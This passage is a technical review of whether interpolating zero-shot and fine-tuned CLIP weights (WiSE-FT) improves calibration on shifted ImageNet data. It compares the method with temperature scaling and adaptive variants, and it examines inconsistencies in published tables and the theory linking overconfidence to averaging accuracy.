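| Standard | 57.5 | 62.4 | 21.9 | 12.1 |
| LP-FT | 59.9 | 61.6 | 14.7 | 14.0 |
| FLYP | 59.4 | 63.4 | 18.4 | 15.3 |
| CaRot | 62.6 | 63.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

The large calibration gain is specific to standard fine-tuning. Interpolation reduced FLYP's ECE by 3.1 points and LP-FT's by only 0.7. In both cases, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell. If these models were overconfident in every bin, their mean confidence rose by about 1 point, and the improvement in ECE came entirely from higher accuracy.

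CaRot is the most informative case for the question of cause. Interpolation raised its accuracy by 1.3 points and left its average ECE unchanged. Accuracy rose on four of the five datasets, while ECE improved on two and worsened on three, always by less than a point. So interpolation can make a model more accurate on shifted data without improving its average calibration.

Better calibration could still contribute to the accuracy gain in other cases. The four methods rank in the same order by accuracy gain as by reduction in ECE, with standard fine-tuning first and CaRot last. This order would be expected if fixing overconfidence raised accuracy. But four models are very few, and higher accuracy automatically lowers an overconfident model's ECE, so the same order would be likely even if calibration had no effect on accuracy.

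CaRot may have gained nothing in calibration because its training already includes something like interpolation. The averaged model it is trained to imitate starts as zero-shot CLIP and moves gradually towards the fine-tuned weights. Adding this self-distillation reduced ECE on shifted data from 18.0% to 7.9%, close to the zero-shot model's 7.4%. Without any interpolation afterwards, CaRot was about as accurate as the interpolated standard model and had an ECE 4 points lower. Interpolation is therefore not the best way to get a calibrated model for anyone able to retrain, but it has the advantage of working on an existing model.

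The final paper's LP-FT figures might come from two different models. In *General Response*, LP-FT had an accuracy of 58.2% and an ECE of 19.4% on shifted data, compared with 59.9% and 14.7% in the final paper. But the LP-FT results after temperature scaling are identical in both documents, so at least part of the final appendix seems to describe the earlier model. If the interpolation results also come from that model, then interpolation lowered LP-FT's ECE by 5.4 points rather than 0.7, and some of that reduction would have come from lower confidence.

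### How the team chose α

Picking α by ECE on ImageNet is sensible because it uses no shifted data, but it differs from common practice. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 by default, and others choose the value with the highest accuracy on held-out ImageNet images. The calibration results above may not apply to models whose α is chosen in those ways.

The rule also doesn't seem to explain all of the results. The choice of α was supposed to minimise ECE on ImageNet itself, where the zero-shot model's ECE is 5.7%.

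| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet ECE before | ImageNet ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| LP-FT | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| FLYP | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| CaRot | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The interpolated FLYP model has a higher ECE than either endpoint, so a search that included α = 0 or α = 1 would never have selected it. Even a search over only the values in between should have found an ECE close to 6.4% near the fine-tuned end, unless ECE changes very abruptly there. Oh and colleagues don't explain this. They might have chosen α on different images from those they tested on, or mixed up results from two training runs. A mix-up would also fit the LP-FT puzzle, since the earlier LP-FT model had an ImageNet ECE of 7.0%, which interpolation would then have lowered as intended.

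These oddities are a reason not to rely on the smaller differences, but they don't cast doubt on the main result for standard fine-tuning, where ECE fell on every dataset, mostly by a wide margin.

### The missing curve

Each row in these tables describes a single value of α, but a user would want to see how calibration changes along the whole line from the zero-shot model to the fine-tuned one. Such curves are common for accuracy. *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (Zhu, Cui and Zhang, 2024) plots one for combinations of zero-shot and fine-tuned ViT-B/16 models, with accuracy peaking at α = 0.5 on ImageNet and at α = 0.3 on the shifted datasets. Published curves of ECE, log loss or Brier score against α are hard to find.

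With standard fine-tuning, ECE is 7.4% at α = 0, 21.9% at α = 1 and 12.1% at the chosen α, which is somewhere in between. Without knowing the chosen α, we can't tell which way the curve of ECE against α bends. A straight line would reach 12.1% at an α of about one third, but there is no particular reason to expect a straight line.

ECE could dip below the zero-shot level at some small α if the zero-shot model is underconfident on a dataset and the fine-tuned model is overconfident. As α increases, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy would then have to pass through zero, or very near it. ECE could be very low at that point if the errors in individual bins were also small. If both models are overconfident, a dip isn't guaranteed, but one could still occur if accuracy rises faster than confidence.

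The best α for calibration may also differ from the best α for accuracy, and both may vary between datasets. It would be useful to plot calibration error against α for one fine-tuned model, which would take no more training, only evaluating perhaps ten interpolated models on the six test sets.

### Averaging weights during training

There is some related evidence on log loss. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) compares standard fine-tuning of CLIP's ViT-B/16 with a running average of the weights, which starts from the zero-shot model. After each training step, the average moves slightly towards the current weights:

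average ← λ · average + (1 − λ) · current weights

The ImageNet experiment uses λ = 0.9999 and 50,000 training steps, so the zero-shot weights make up 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7%, of the final average. A second experiment, on the DomainNet dataset, uses λ = 0.9995 and 5,000 steps, which raises their share to about 8%. The rest of the average comes from weights along the training path, with the latest counting the most. This averaging therefore pulls the model towards the zero-shot weights much less than WiSE-FT does at α = 0.5.

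DomainNet contains photographs, which served as the reference data, and four other styles of picture, such as paintings and clip art. The table shows averages over those four styles and over four shifted versions of ImageNet (all the usual ones except ObjectNet). Each result for the fine-tuned and averaged models is a mean of five training runs.

| Shifted data | Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Log loss |
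|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Zero-shot | 59.3 | 4.6 | 1.65 |
| ImageNet | Fine-tuned | 57.1 | 13.4 | 1.97 |
| ImageNet | Running average | 58.0 | 12.0 | 1.87 |
| DomainNet | Zero-shot | 58.3 | 4.4 | 2.04 |
| DomainNet | Fine-tuned | 54.7 | 15.8 | 2.51 |
| DomainNet | Running average | 58.0 | 13.8 | 2.28 |

The running average had lower ECE and log loss than the fine-tuned model on all eight shifted datasets. As with WiSE-FT, the zero-shot model was still much better calibrated than the average. Higher accuracy could again account for most of the change in ECE. On DomainNet, for example, accuracy rose by 3.4 points and ECE fell by only 2.0. The drop in log loss may also partly reflect higher accuracy.

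Oh and colleagues give no error bars for ImageNet, but the repeated runs in *Lipsum-FT* also help to judge their results. In those runs, the ECE of the standard fine-tuned model on the shifted versions of ImageNet had a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points. The 9.8-point drop after interpolation is much larger than that. So is the gap of almost 5 points between the two LP-FT models, which suggests that the team changed the training recipe between versions.

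The size of the calibration problem depends heavily on the fine-tuning recipe. Over the same four datasets, the standard fine-tuned model had an ECE of 13.4% in *Lipsum-FT* and 20.4% in the experiments of Oh and colleagues, who used a learning rate three times as high. Fine-tuning can't explain why the zero-shot model's ECE also differed, at 4.6% and 7.3%, but different captions or bins might. ECE values are therefore safer to compare within a paper than between papers. A drop of 9.8 points may also be more than interpolation would achieve for a gently fine-tuned model.

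### Choosing α for each image

Newer methods vary α from image to image to rely more on whichever endpoint model is more likely to be right. Because the true label is unknown at test time, several of them use confidence to decide which model to trust.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DaWin*, use entropy, giving more weight to the model whose probability is less spread out. If H₀ is the zero-shot model's entropy on an image and H₁ is the fine-tuned model's, then

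α = exp(−H₁) / (exp(−H₀) + exp(−H₁))

If the zero-shot model's entropy is 2 and the fine-tuned model's is 1, α is 0.73, and the interpolated model for that image is closer to the fine-tuned one. A badly overconfident fine-tuned model would get too much weight this way, so DaWin first applies temperature scaling to both models, using ImageNet data. With ViT-B/16, DaWin averaged 66.9% accuracy on the five shifted datasets, compared with 64.2% for WiSE-FT with a single α, and accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same.

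DaWin's accuracy shows that confidence can help decide how to mix two models, but not that the mixture is well calibrated, and the paper's entropy measurements on ImageNet-A give some cause for concern. With ViT-B/32, a simple weight average (WiSE-FT) had lower entropy than either endpoint, and DaWin's models had the lowest entropy of all. The paper treats this as a good sign because low entropy tends to go with low log loss. But these models are usually wrong on ImageNet-A. WiSE-FT got 29.4% right, compared with 24.7% for the fine-tuned model and 31.4% for the zero-shot model. Since WiSE-FT was less accurate than the zero-shot model and had lower entropy, it was probably more overconfident.

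This result is also hard to reconcile with the estimate above that interpolation lowered mean confidence on ImageNet-A by 7 points. The two experiments used different networks, and entropy is not the same as top-class confidence. The temperature scaling might also matter. It usually raises the entropy of an overconfident model, so if the team scaled the endpoints but not the average, the average would look more confident by comparison.

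Zhu and colleagues collect the training images that the fine-tuned model gets right and the zero-shot model gets wrong. They then give the fine-tuned model more weight on test images that resemble those, rather than relying on confidence. Their method averages the models' outputs instead of their weights, so it has to run both models. With ViT-B/16 it reached 61.8% accuracy on the shifted datasets, 1.2 points more than ordinary weight interpolation. Like DaWin, it is meant to raise accuracy, and the main results include no measure of calibration.

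In *Robust Fine-Tuning and Adaptation of Zero-Shot Models via Adaptive Weight-Space Ensembling*, Döbler, Feil and colleagues (2024) adjust α during testing to minimise the entropy of the predictions. This is the riskiest approach for calibration because it favours confident predictions whether or not they are correct.

Other methods that adapt CLIP at test time can raise accuracy on shifted data while making calibration much worse. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* reports that TPS raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 on four shifted versions of ImageNet from 57.2% to 63.2%, but ECE rose from 5.0% to 28.5%. TPT, a milder method that adjusts the captions for each image, gained 2.6 points of accuracy and more than doubled ECE, to 12.1%. Neither method interpolates weights, so these figures don't apply directly to interpolated models, but they are a good reason to measure the calibration of any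 adaptive version of WiSE-FT separately.

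## Whether the gain survives temperature scaling

The simplest way to test the calibration gain is to temperature-scale the fine-tuned model alone and see whether interpolation still has an advantage. Oh and colleagues did this with the same fine-tuned models they interpolated. They chose both the temperature and α by lowest ECE on ImageNet, so each method had one parameter to set and neither used shifted data.

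For standard fine-tuning, the two methods came out almost level on shifted data. The figures are ECE in percent.

| Test set | Fine-tuned, temperature-scaled | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 18.0 | 15.1 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 14.1 | 13.9 |
| ObjectNet | 18.2 | 15.3 |
| Average of the five shifts | 12.6 | 12.1 |

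Without correction, the fine-tuned model's average calibration error on the shifted datasets was 21.9%. Temperature scaling reduced it by 9.3 points and interpolation by 9.8, so temperature scaling alone achieved nearly all of interpolation's gain. Interpolation did better on the three datasets where the fine-tuned model was worst calibrated, though the difference on sketches was tiny. Temperature scaling did better on the other two shifted datasets and clearly better on ImageNet.

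The two corrected models have about the same ECE, but the interpolated model is 4.9 points more accurate. If both are overconfident in every bin, mean confidence on the shifted datasets is about 70% for the temperature-scaled model and 74.5% for the interpolated one. Temperature scaling reduced ECE entirely by lowering confidence, while interpolation lowered confidence about half as much and got the rest of its improvement from higher accuracy. Someone who wants one good classifier would therefore still choose the interpolated model.

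Temperature scaling looks stronger against interpolation for two of the other fine-tuning methods.

| Fine-tuning method | Shifted ECE, temperature-scaled | Shifted ECE, interpolated | ImageNet ECE, temperature-scaled | ImageNet ECE, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.6 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| LP-FT | 9.8 | 14.0 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| FLYP | 12.2 | 15.3 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| CaRot | 9.3 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

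For LP-FT and FLYP, temperature scaling gave a lower ECE on all six test sets. But these are the two odd rows described earlier. The LP-FT row may compare two different networks, and the interpolated FLYP model doesn't fit the team's rule for choosing α.

The temperature-scaling results contain another error. The rows for zero-shot CLIP and FLYP are identical in all seven columns. If the zero-shot row were correct, temperature scaling would have raised that model's average ECE on shifted data from 7.4% to 12.2%, so the zero-shot row is unusable. The numbers look more like FLYP's, since they are close to those for standard fine-tuning on every dataset, but the table alone isn't enough to confirm this.

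CaRot is the exception. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE on ImageNet from 4.7% to 4.0% but raised its average on the shifted datasets from 7.9% to 9.3%, and its ECE on ImageNet-A from 12.4% to 15.2%. This is probably because CaRot was underconfident on ImageNet. The best temperature there would then be below 1, which raises confidence on every dataset, including those where the model was already overconfident. Much the same happened to a fifth model, Lipsum-FT, which adds a regularisation term to ordinary fine-tuning. Its average rose from 9.1% to 10.0%. Temperature scaling therefore works well for a badly overconfident fine-tuned model but can harm one that is already fairly well calibrated.

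The baseline might be weaker than necessary. After temperature scaling, all five fine-tuned models had an ImageNet ECE between 3.8% and 4.6%, about twice what Guo and colleagues reached on their two ImageNet networks. Temperature scaling may not be able to lower the ECE of these models any further, or the team may have tried only a few temperatures.

### Why a temperature fitted on ImageNet falls short

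A temperature can correct only the overconfidence present in the data used to fit it, and ImageNet images don't show how far accuracy will fall on other images. On ImageNet, the standard fine-tuned model is right 81.5% of the time with a mean confidence of about 90%, again assuming it is overconfident throughout. A modest correction closes that gap. On ImageNet-A, accuracy is 37.5 points lower but confidence is only about 16 points lower, so the gap is 30 points. The same correction reduces it to 18 points, with confidence around 62% and accuracy at 44%.

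Lin and colleagues had the same problem with their own fine-tuned CLIP model. A temperature tuned on ImageNet failed to calibrate it on the shifted datasets, where it was more overconfident. Before CLIP, an influential 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues had already found that models are much less calibrated under distribution shift, according to *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022).

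This leaves open whether a single temperature could be enough if the right one were known. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this fairly directly on a smaller network, ResNet-18, in *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration*. They used four image datasets, each divided into four domains, such as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For each dataset, they trained the network on three domains and tested it on the fourth, with each domain held out in turn. The table gives the average ECE, in percent, with no scaling, with a temperature fitted on held-out images from the three training domains, and with a temperature fitted on the test domain itself.

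| Image collection | No scaling | Fitted on training domains | Fitted on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9.8 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| VLCS | 16.9 | 14.0 | 8.7 |
| Office-Home | 10.5 | 9.8 | 3.1 |
| Digits-DG | 12.6 | 11.1 | 4.7 |

A temperature fitted on the training domains gave 9% to 36% of the ECE reduction that one fitted on labels from the test domain gave. On three of the four collections, most of the ECE left after scaling with the training-domain temperature came from using the wrong temperature. But even the test-domain temperature left 3 to 9 points of ECE, and on VLCS this was more than half of what remained after scaling with the training-domain temperature.

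Temperature scaling doesn't always do this badly on shifted data. Wang, Chen and Su (2024), in *Domain-Adaptive and Subgroup-Specific Cascaded Temperature Regression for Out-of-Distribution Calibration*, found that temperature scaling cut ECE from 21.7% to 12.4% on corrupted TinyImageNet images, and from 6.1% to 1.7% on a new test set for the standard image benchmark CIFAR-10. But for a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, it made calibration worse on all four shifted test sets, in one case raising ECE from 18.8% to 22.2%. A temperature below 1 would explain this too, because a network can easily be a little underconfident on clean digits and badly overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

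### Letting the temperature vary

One response, from Yu and colleagues, is to fit an ordinary temperature on each of several labelled domains, then train a linear regression to predict an image's temperature from the network's internal features. At test time, they use the regression to set a temperature for each new image, without its label or domain name.

The main test used ImageNet-C, which has 75 corrupted versions of ImageNet's test images (15 types of corruption at five levels of severity). With the clean images, that makes 76 domains. Fitting one temperature on all of them together gave good calibration on the pooled data but not on individual domains. On domains held out of the fitting, a ResNet-50's average ECE was 6.9% with no scaling, 5.7% with one temperature and 4.6% with temperatures predicted by the regression. On microscope images of cells from new experiments, the figures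 were 26.2%, 13.8% and 5.3%.

The ImageNet-C test is easier than it sounds because the team fitted temperatures on clean images and on the mildest and most severe corruptions, then tested on the levels in between. Every unseen domain therefore fell between similar domains used for fitting. When Choi and colleagues tried the method with only three training domains, it did no better than a single temperature on two of their four collections and barely better on the other two. The method is even less suited to a user who has only ImageNet and wants good calibration on sketches.

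Choi and colleagues' own method still uses a single temperature but accounts for changes in image style and content when fitting it. In the early layers of an image network, the mean and spread of each channel's activations carry much of a picture's style. The method swaps these statistics between held-out images, and separately swaps content between images of the same class. It then chooses a temperature that keeps the log loss low and makes the predictions agree before and after each swap. This lowered the average ECE on PACS to 4.3%, close to the 3.6% obtained with a temperature fitted on the test domain.

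On photographs, which the pretrained network already handled well, ECE rose from 1.3% to 8.6%. Together with the results for the other three PACS domains, this shows that adjusting a single number can improve calibration on unfamiliar data while worsening it on familiar data.

Another approach uses ordinary held-out data to learn how to set a temperature for each image. In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) model where each class's images usually lie in the classifier's feature space. A small second network predicts the temperature from how typical an image is of each class. Images that are atypical of every class tend to get a higher temperature and so lower confidence.

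On corrupted CIFAR images, this helped much less than one might hope. The team's results below give ECE in percent for networks trained with the usual log loss.

| Corrupted data | Network | No scaling | One temperature | Temperature per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 15.7 | 12.2 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 18.5 | 12.7 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 18.6 | 12.3 | 12.2 |
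| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 24.3 | 11.8 | 11.7 |

Only one of the four rows shows a gain of more than 0.2 points over a single temperature, and that gain is about as large as the variation between training runs. The temperature predictor was trained on clean images, so it may have learned little about how corruption affects accuracy.

Wang and colleagues deal with this by transforming the held-out images in many ways to create artificial shifts. They then train a network to predict suitable temperatures from a summary of the classifier's outputs on a whole test set. The temperatures depend first on the predicted class and then on the level of confidence. On corrupted TinyImageNet, this method had an ECE of 3.8%, compared with 12.4% for ordinary temperature scaling. Fitting one temperature on perturbed images reduced ECE to 6.9%, so artificial shifts account for much of the improvement. But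 on the new CIFAR-10 test set, where the shift was mild, that simpler fix raised ECE from 1.7% to 8.5%.

These methods are a stronger baseline for interpolation than ordinary temperature scaling. Those that give different images different temperatures can also change which of two images gets the more confident prediction. Most of the methods need several labelled domains, a good guess about the kinds of shift to expect, or a batch of test images. The method from Joy and colleagues needs only ordinary held-out data, but it improved little on a single temperature when tested on corrupted images. Interpolation needs only the zero-shot weights. All these methods work on a finished network, so a user could apply any of them after interpolating.

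Softening confidence during training also reduced calibration error more when the amount of softening depended on the image. Oh and colleagues tried replacing CaRot's self-distillation, which works this way, with label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount. Average ECE on shifted data was 7.9% with self-distillation, 12.6% with label smoothing and 18.0% with neither. The label smoothing figure is about the same as FLYP's ECE after temperature scaling. However, self-distillation also raised accuracy by 3 points, which could account for more than half of its lead over label smoothing.

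### The comparison that would settle it

A fair test would apply temperature scaling to both the fine-tuned model and the interpolated one, since scaling only the fine-tuned model would give it an advantage. For standard fine-tuning, Oh and colleagues' results provide three of the six values this test needs. The values are average ECE on the five shifted datasets, in percent.

| Temperature | Fine-tuned | Interpolated |
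|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 12.1 |
| Fitted on ImageNet | 12.6 | Not reported |
| Fitted on each shifted dataset | Not reported | Not reported |

The most important missing number is the interpolated model's ECE after its own temperature scaling on ImageNet. It would probably be below 12.1%. The interpolated model's ECE was 7.1% on ImageNet and 8.7% on the slightly harder ImageNet-V2, as expected if the model is overconfident on both. Its best temperature would then be above 1, which would lower its confidence on the shifted datasets as well. If so, interpolation would keep some advantage over the scaled fine-tuned model, but there is no good way to estimate how much. CaRot shows that the correction can also change confidence in the wrong direction.

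The bottom row would help to explain any advantage. If interpolation merely shrinks all of the fine-tuned model's logits by the same factor, a temperature fitted on ImageNet would make the two models identical, and the gain would vanish in the middle row. If interpolation instead makes accuracy hold up better on shifted data, or makes confidence fall more when accuracy does, the gain should remain in the middle row. Much of it would then disappear in the bottom row, where each model gets a temperature suited to the dataset. Any advantage left there would mean that the interpolated model's confidence tracks its chance of being right more closely from image to image.

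In an invented example, three models each classify the same 60 shifted images into two classes, and each gets 44 right. Each model is more confident about one half of the images than the other, and the ECE calculation treats each half as a bin.

| Model | More confident half | Less confident half | ECE | Lowest ECE at any temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 98% confidence, 20 of 30 right | 88% confidence, 24 of 30 right | 19.8% | 10.7% |
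| Interpolated, with logits halved | 88% confidence, 20 of 30 right | 73% confidence, 24 of 30 right | 14.2% | 10.7% |
| Interpolated, with better ranking | 98% confidence, 24 of 30 right | 88% confidence, 20 of 30 right | 19.8% | 0% |

Before scaling, the model with halved logits looks better calibrated than the fine-tuned model, while the model with better ranking does not. After scaling, the model with better ranking is the best calibrated of the three. The fine-tuned model does best at a temperature of about 5.8 and the model with halved logits at about 2.9, where they give exactly the same probabilities. The model with better ranking also does best at about 2.9, where its confidences become 80% and 67%, matching its accuracy in each half. No temperature can make the fine-tuned model's confidences match its accuracy in each half, because it is more confident about the images it more often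 gets wrong.

ECE doesn't always reflect differences in ranking, though, since a model that gives every image the same confidence can still have an ECE of zero. The comparison should therefore include AUROC, which is 0.41 for the first two models in the table and 0.59 for the third. Selective accuracy, the accuracy on the images where a model is most confident, is easier to relate to practice. If each model classified only the half of the images it was most confident about, the first two would be right 67% of the time and the third 80%.

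In real models, interpolation also changes which images are classified correctly, which makes the measurement harder. AUROC depends on which mistakes remain, so a model that fixes its easiest mistakes could become more accurate but have a lower AUROC. Selective accuracy rises with both better ranking and higher overall accuracy. Reporting both measures, along with accuracy, mean confidence and log loss, would let readers separate these effects.

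The experiment itself would be simple:

- Fix α in advance, at 0.5 and at whatever value is most accurate on held-out ImageNet images, so that the choice of α doesn't favour calibration.
- Save the logits of the zero-shot, fine-tuned and interpolated models on every test set.
- Fit one temperature per model on held-out ImageNet images, and another on half of each shifted dataset.
- Measure everything on the other half, with the same bins for every model, and repeat with the halves swapped.

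It would be best to choose each temperature twice, once by log loss and once by ECE, because the two can disagree. On three of the four PACS domains, for example, Choi and colleagues' cautious temperature had a lower ECE than the temperature fitted by log loss on the test domain's own labels. None of this needs training beyond the original fine-tuning, although several fine-tuning runs would show whether a difference as small as the half-point in Oh and colleagues' averages is larger than the variation between runs.

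Results from Joy and colleagues suggest that a single temperature has little effect on how a classifier ranks its predictions by confidence. They scored how well a classifier avoids mistakes by declining to answer when its confidence is low, with higher scores being better. For a ResNet-50, a single temperature changed the score from 94.0 to 93.6 on CIFAR-100 and from 79.8 to 79.6 on TinyImageNet. If an interpolated model beat its fine-tuned endpoint by several points on a measure like this, differences in the overall scale of the logits would be unlikely to explain the gain.

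## What theory says about confidence and accuracy in a weight average

Calibrating a finished interpolated model, whether with one temperature or a separate one for each image, doesn't change the predicted class for any image, so the model's low ECE can't be what makes it accurate. This rules out one of two possible meanings of the claim that better calibration makes interpolated models more accurate.

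Changing the confidence of the zero-shot or fine-tuned model before averaging, for example by shrinking its logits, can change the predicted class. When the two models disagree, the average tends to follow the one with the larger margin.

### Rescaling one endpoint

Here are two invented images with two possible classes. The first class is correct for both.

| | Zero-shot logits | Fine-tuned logits | Equal average | Equal average with fine-tuned logits divided by 6 |
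|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | (1.0, 0.4), right | (0, 3), wrong | (0.5, 1.7), wrong | (0.5, 0.45), right |
| Image 2 | (0.2, 0.8), wrong | (3, 0), right | (1.6, 0.4), right | (0.35, 0.4), wrong |

The division fixes the problem on image 1 but creates one on image 2. On both images, the zero-shot model has a confidence of 65% and the fine-tuned model 95%, so confidence alone can't distinguish the two cases. Whether the division helps overall depends on which case is more common.

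Calibration determines how often each model is right when the two disagree. With two classes, the gap between a model's logits is the logarithm of the odds it gives to its answer. If both models are calibrated, the classes are equally common and the models' outputs are independent given the true class, then adding the gaps gives the correct combined log odds. A fine-tuned model that is right 95% of the time at this confidence would be right in about 92% of these disagreements, so dividing its logits by 6 would be a mistake. If it is right only 62% of the time, the division correctly reduces its gap from 3 to about 0.5. The zero-shot model would then be right in 525 of every 1,000 such disagreements, so the division would correct 525 answers and spoil 475, a net gain of 50.

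Calibrating both endpoints is a sensible way to set their relative scale, but the conditions that make it ideal don't hold for WiSE-FT. The fine-tuned model starts from the zero-shot weights, so the two probably share many errors. The right scale also depends on the data, because the fine-tuned model is much more overconfident on most shifted datasets than on ImageNet. Dividing its logits by a number large enough to correct its overconfidence on sketches could give it too little influence on ordinary photographs.

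### The linear case

When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, dividing the fine-tuned logits by a temperature is equivalent to choosing a smaller α, as far as predictions go. In this case, as Wortsman and colleagues noted, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. Write z₀ for the zero-shot logits and z₁ for the fine-tuned logits. Dividing z₁ by T before mixing gives

(1 − α) · z₀ + (α/T) · z₁

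The two coefficients no longer add up to 1. Dividing the whole expression by their sum, (1 − α) + α/T, fixes that without changing the top class. The result is an ordinary mixture of the unscaled logits with the coefficient

α′ = (α/T) / ((1 − α) + α/T)

With α = 0.5 and T = 2, α′ is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. With T = 6, as in the table above, it is 1/7. Mixing 6/7 of the zero-shot logits with 1/7 of the fine-tuned ones gets image 1 right and image 2 wrong.

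The two mixtures predict the same classes but with different confidence. For α = 0.5 and T = 2, the scaled mixture has logits 0.75 times as large as the unscaled mixture at α′ = 1/3. Fitting a temperature afterwards would remove that difference.

If the zero-shot model also gets a temperature, T₀, only the ratio of the two temperatures affects the predictions:

α′ / (1 − α′) = (α / (1 − α)) × (T₀ / T)

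Giving both endpoints the same temperature therefore doesn't change accuracy, however much it improves their calibration. Every choice of temperatures corresponds to some α between 0 and 1, so trying the whole range of α on a dataset already gives every accuracy that endpoint scaling could produce there. Calibration could still help to pick a good α without labels from the shifted data, but it can't give higher accuracy than the best α.

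### Why the equivalence breaks in deep networks

End-to-end fine-tuning changes the layers that compute an image's features as well as the classifier that reads them. Take the simplest case, a network with one layer of each kind and nothing non-linear between them. Its logits are B · A · x, where x is the image, A computes the features and B is the classifier. Averaging the weights gives

((1 − α) · B₀ + α · B₁) · ((1 − α) · A₀ + α · A₁) · x

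Multiplying this out produces four terms. Two pair a classifier with its own network's features. The other two pair the zero-shot classifier with the fine-tuned features and the fine-tuned classifier with the zero-shot features, which neither original network does. An average of the two networks' outputs contains only the matched pairs.

Dividing the fine-tuned classifier by T shrinks the terms that contain it, while lowering α shrinks every term that contains a fine-tuned layer. The table gives the share of each pairing, with each column rescaled to sum to 1.

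| Classifier | Features | α = 0.5 | α = 0.5, fine-tuned classifier divided by 2 | α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Zero-shot | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned | Zero-shot | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The last two columns differ, so the linear result does not carry over. Dividing the classifier by 2 still leaves the fine-tuned features with half of the total. Lin and colleagues similarly note that temperature scaling in WiSE-FT acts on the output, so the lower layers can still be out of balance.

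They also analyse a two-layer network with a non-linear step, assuming that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Weight averaging and output averaging then give the same terms proportional to the change in one layer, but differ in the term where the changes in both layers multiply each other. If one endpoint is the zero-shot model, that term is scaled by α in the output average and by α² in the weight average, so at α = 0.5 it is half as large in the weight average.

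A more basic problem is that the endpoints' confidence doesn't fully determine what their weight average will do. Suppose a network has two layers, each a single number. A zero-shot network with weights 1 and 1 multiplies its input by 1. A fine-tuned network with weights 3 and 3 multiplies it by 9, and so does one with weights 9 and 1, so these two fine-tuned networks always have the same confidence. But averaging the first with the zero-shot network gives weights 2 and 2, which multiply the input by 4, while averaging the second gives weights 5 and 1, which multiply it by 5. Real fine-tuning stays much closer to its starting point than in this example.

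### Proposition 4: the cost of one overconfident endpoint

Lin and colleagues give the most direct theoretical argument that overconfidence harms accuracy. They start from the idea that averaging helps when two models make different mistakes. For example, suppose two models classify a photograph of a dog with brown fur standing on grass. One relies partly on backgrounds and predicts "cow", with logits of 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel. The other relies partly on fur and predicts "camel", with logits of 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Averaging their logits gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so the combined prediction is "dog", which is correct.

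This works only if the models' logits have similar scales. Multiplying the second model's logits by 5 changes the sum to (2.4, 0.6, 3.0), which makes "camel" the top-scoring class.

Proposition 4 calculates this for three classes and two kinds of features. Invariant features, such as the animal's shape, always indicate the right class. Spurious features, such as the background, do so in the training data. On shifted data, each spurious feature is redrawn at random with probability p, so it indicates each wrong class with probability p/3. Each model uses two invariant and three spurious features, and the models share no features. A feature adds 1 to the logit of the class it indicates.

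A single model always fails when all three of its spurious features indicate the same wrong class, which then beats the right class by 3 to 2. It can also tie at 2 to 2 and guess. At p = 0.9, its accuracy is 86.5%. (The formula in the main text gives 91.9%, but the proof and the simulations support 86.5%.) An equal average of the two models uses four invariant and six spurious features. It can fail only if at least four spurious features indicate the same wrong class, and its accuracy rises to 97.3%.

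Lin and colleagues then make one model overconfident by multiplying both its feature layer and its classifier by λ, which multiplies its logits by λ². For example, logits of (2, 1, 1) give a confidence of 0.576, but at λ = √5 they become (10, 5, 5) and the confidence rises to 0.99.

The average's logits are now proportional to the first model's logits plus λ² times the overconfident model's. When all three spurious features mislead the overconfident model, its term puts the wrong class ahead by λ². The first model's logits can put the right class ahead by at most 5, when all five of its features indicate that class. Once λ² is above 5, the first model can never correct this mistake. The proposition states that the average then loses more than 34p³/729 in accuracy compared with λ = 1. At p = 0.9 this bound is 3.4 percentage points, and the exact loss is about 3.8.

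According to the paper, similar results hold for other values of λ above 1. Repeating the count for smaller values shows a more gradual change. These figures are for p = 0.9.

| λ² | Confidence when the original logits are (2, 1, 1) | Accuracy of the equal average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 97.3% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 97.3% |
| 2.5 | 86% | 96.0% |
| 3.5 | 94% | 94.6% |
| 4.5 | 98% | 93.9% |
| 5.5 | 99% | 93.5% |

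In this example, mild overconfidence does not reduce accuracy. Until λ² reaches 2, the extra mistakes from following the overconfident model exactly offset the extra correct answers. Even severe overconfidence removes only about a third of the benefit of averaging, leaving accuracy at 93.5%, which is 7 points higher than either model alone.

The proposition is about an imbalance in confidence between the two models. Multiplying both models' logits by 5 would make both extremely confident but leave the average as accurate as before. An underconfident zero-shot model would reduce the average's accuracy as much as an overconfident fine-tuned one would.

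Tuning α would also avoid the predicted loss, which comes from using α = 0.5 with unbalanced endpoints. At λ = √5, the equal average makes the same predictions as an average of the original logits with α′ = 5/6, which gives one model five times the weight of the other. Setting α ≈ 0.31 in the weight average would restore the balance completely.

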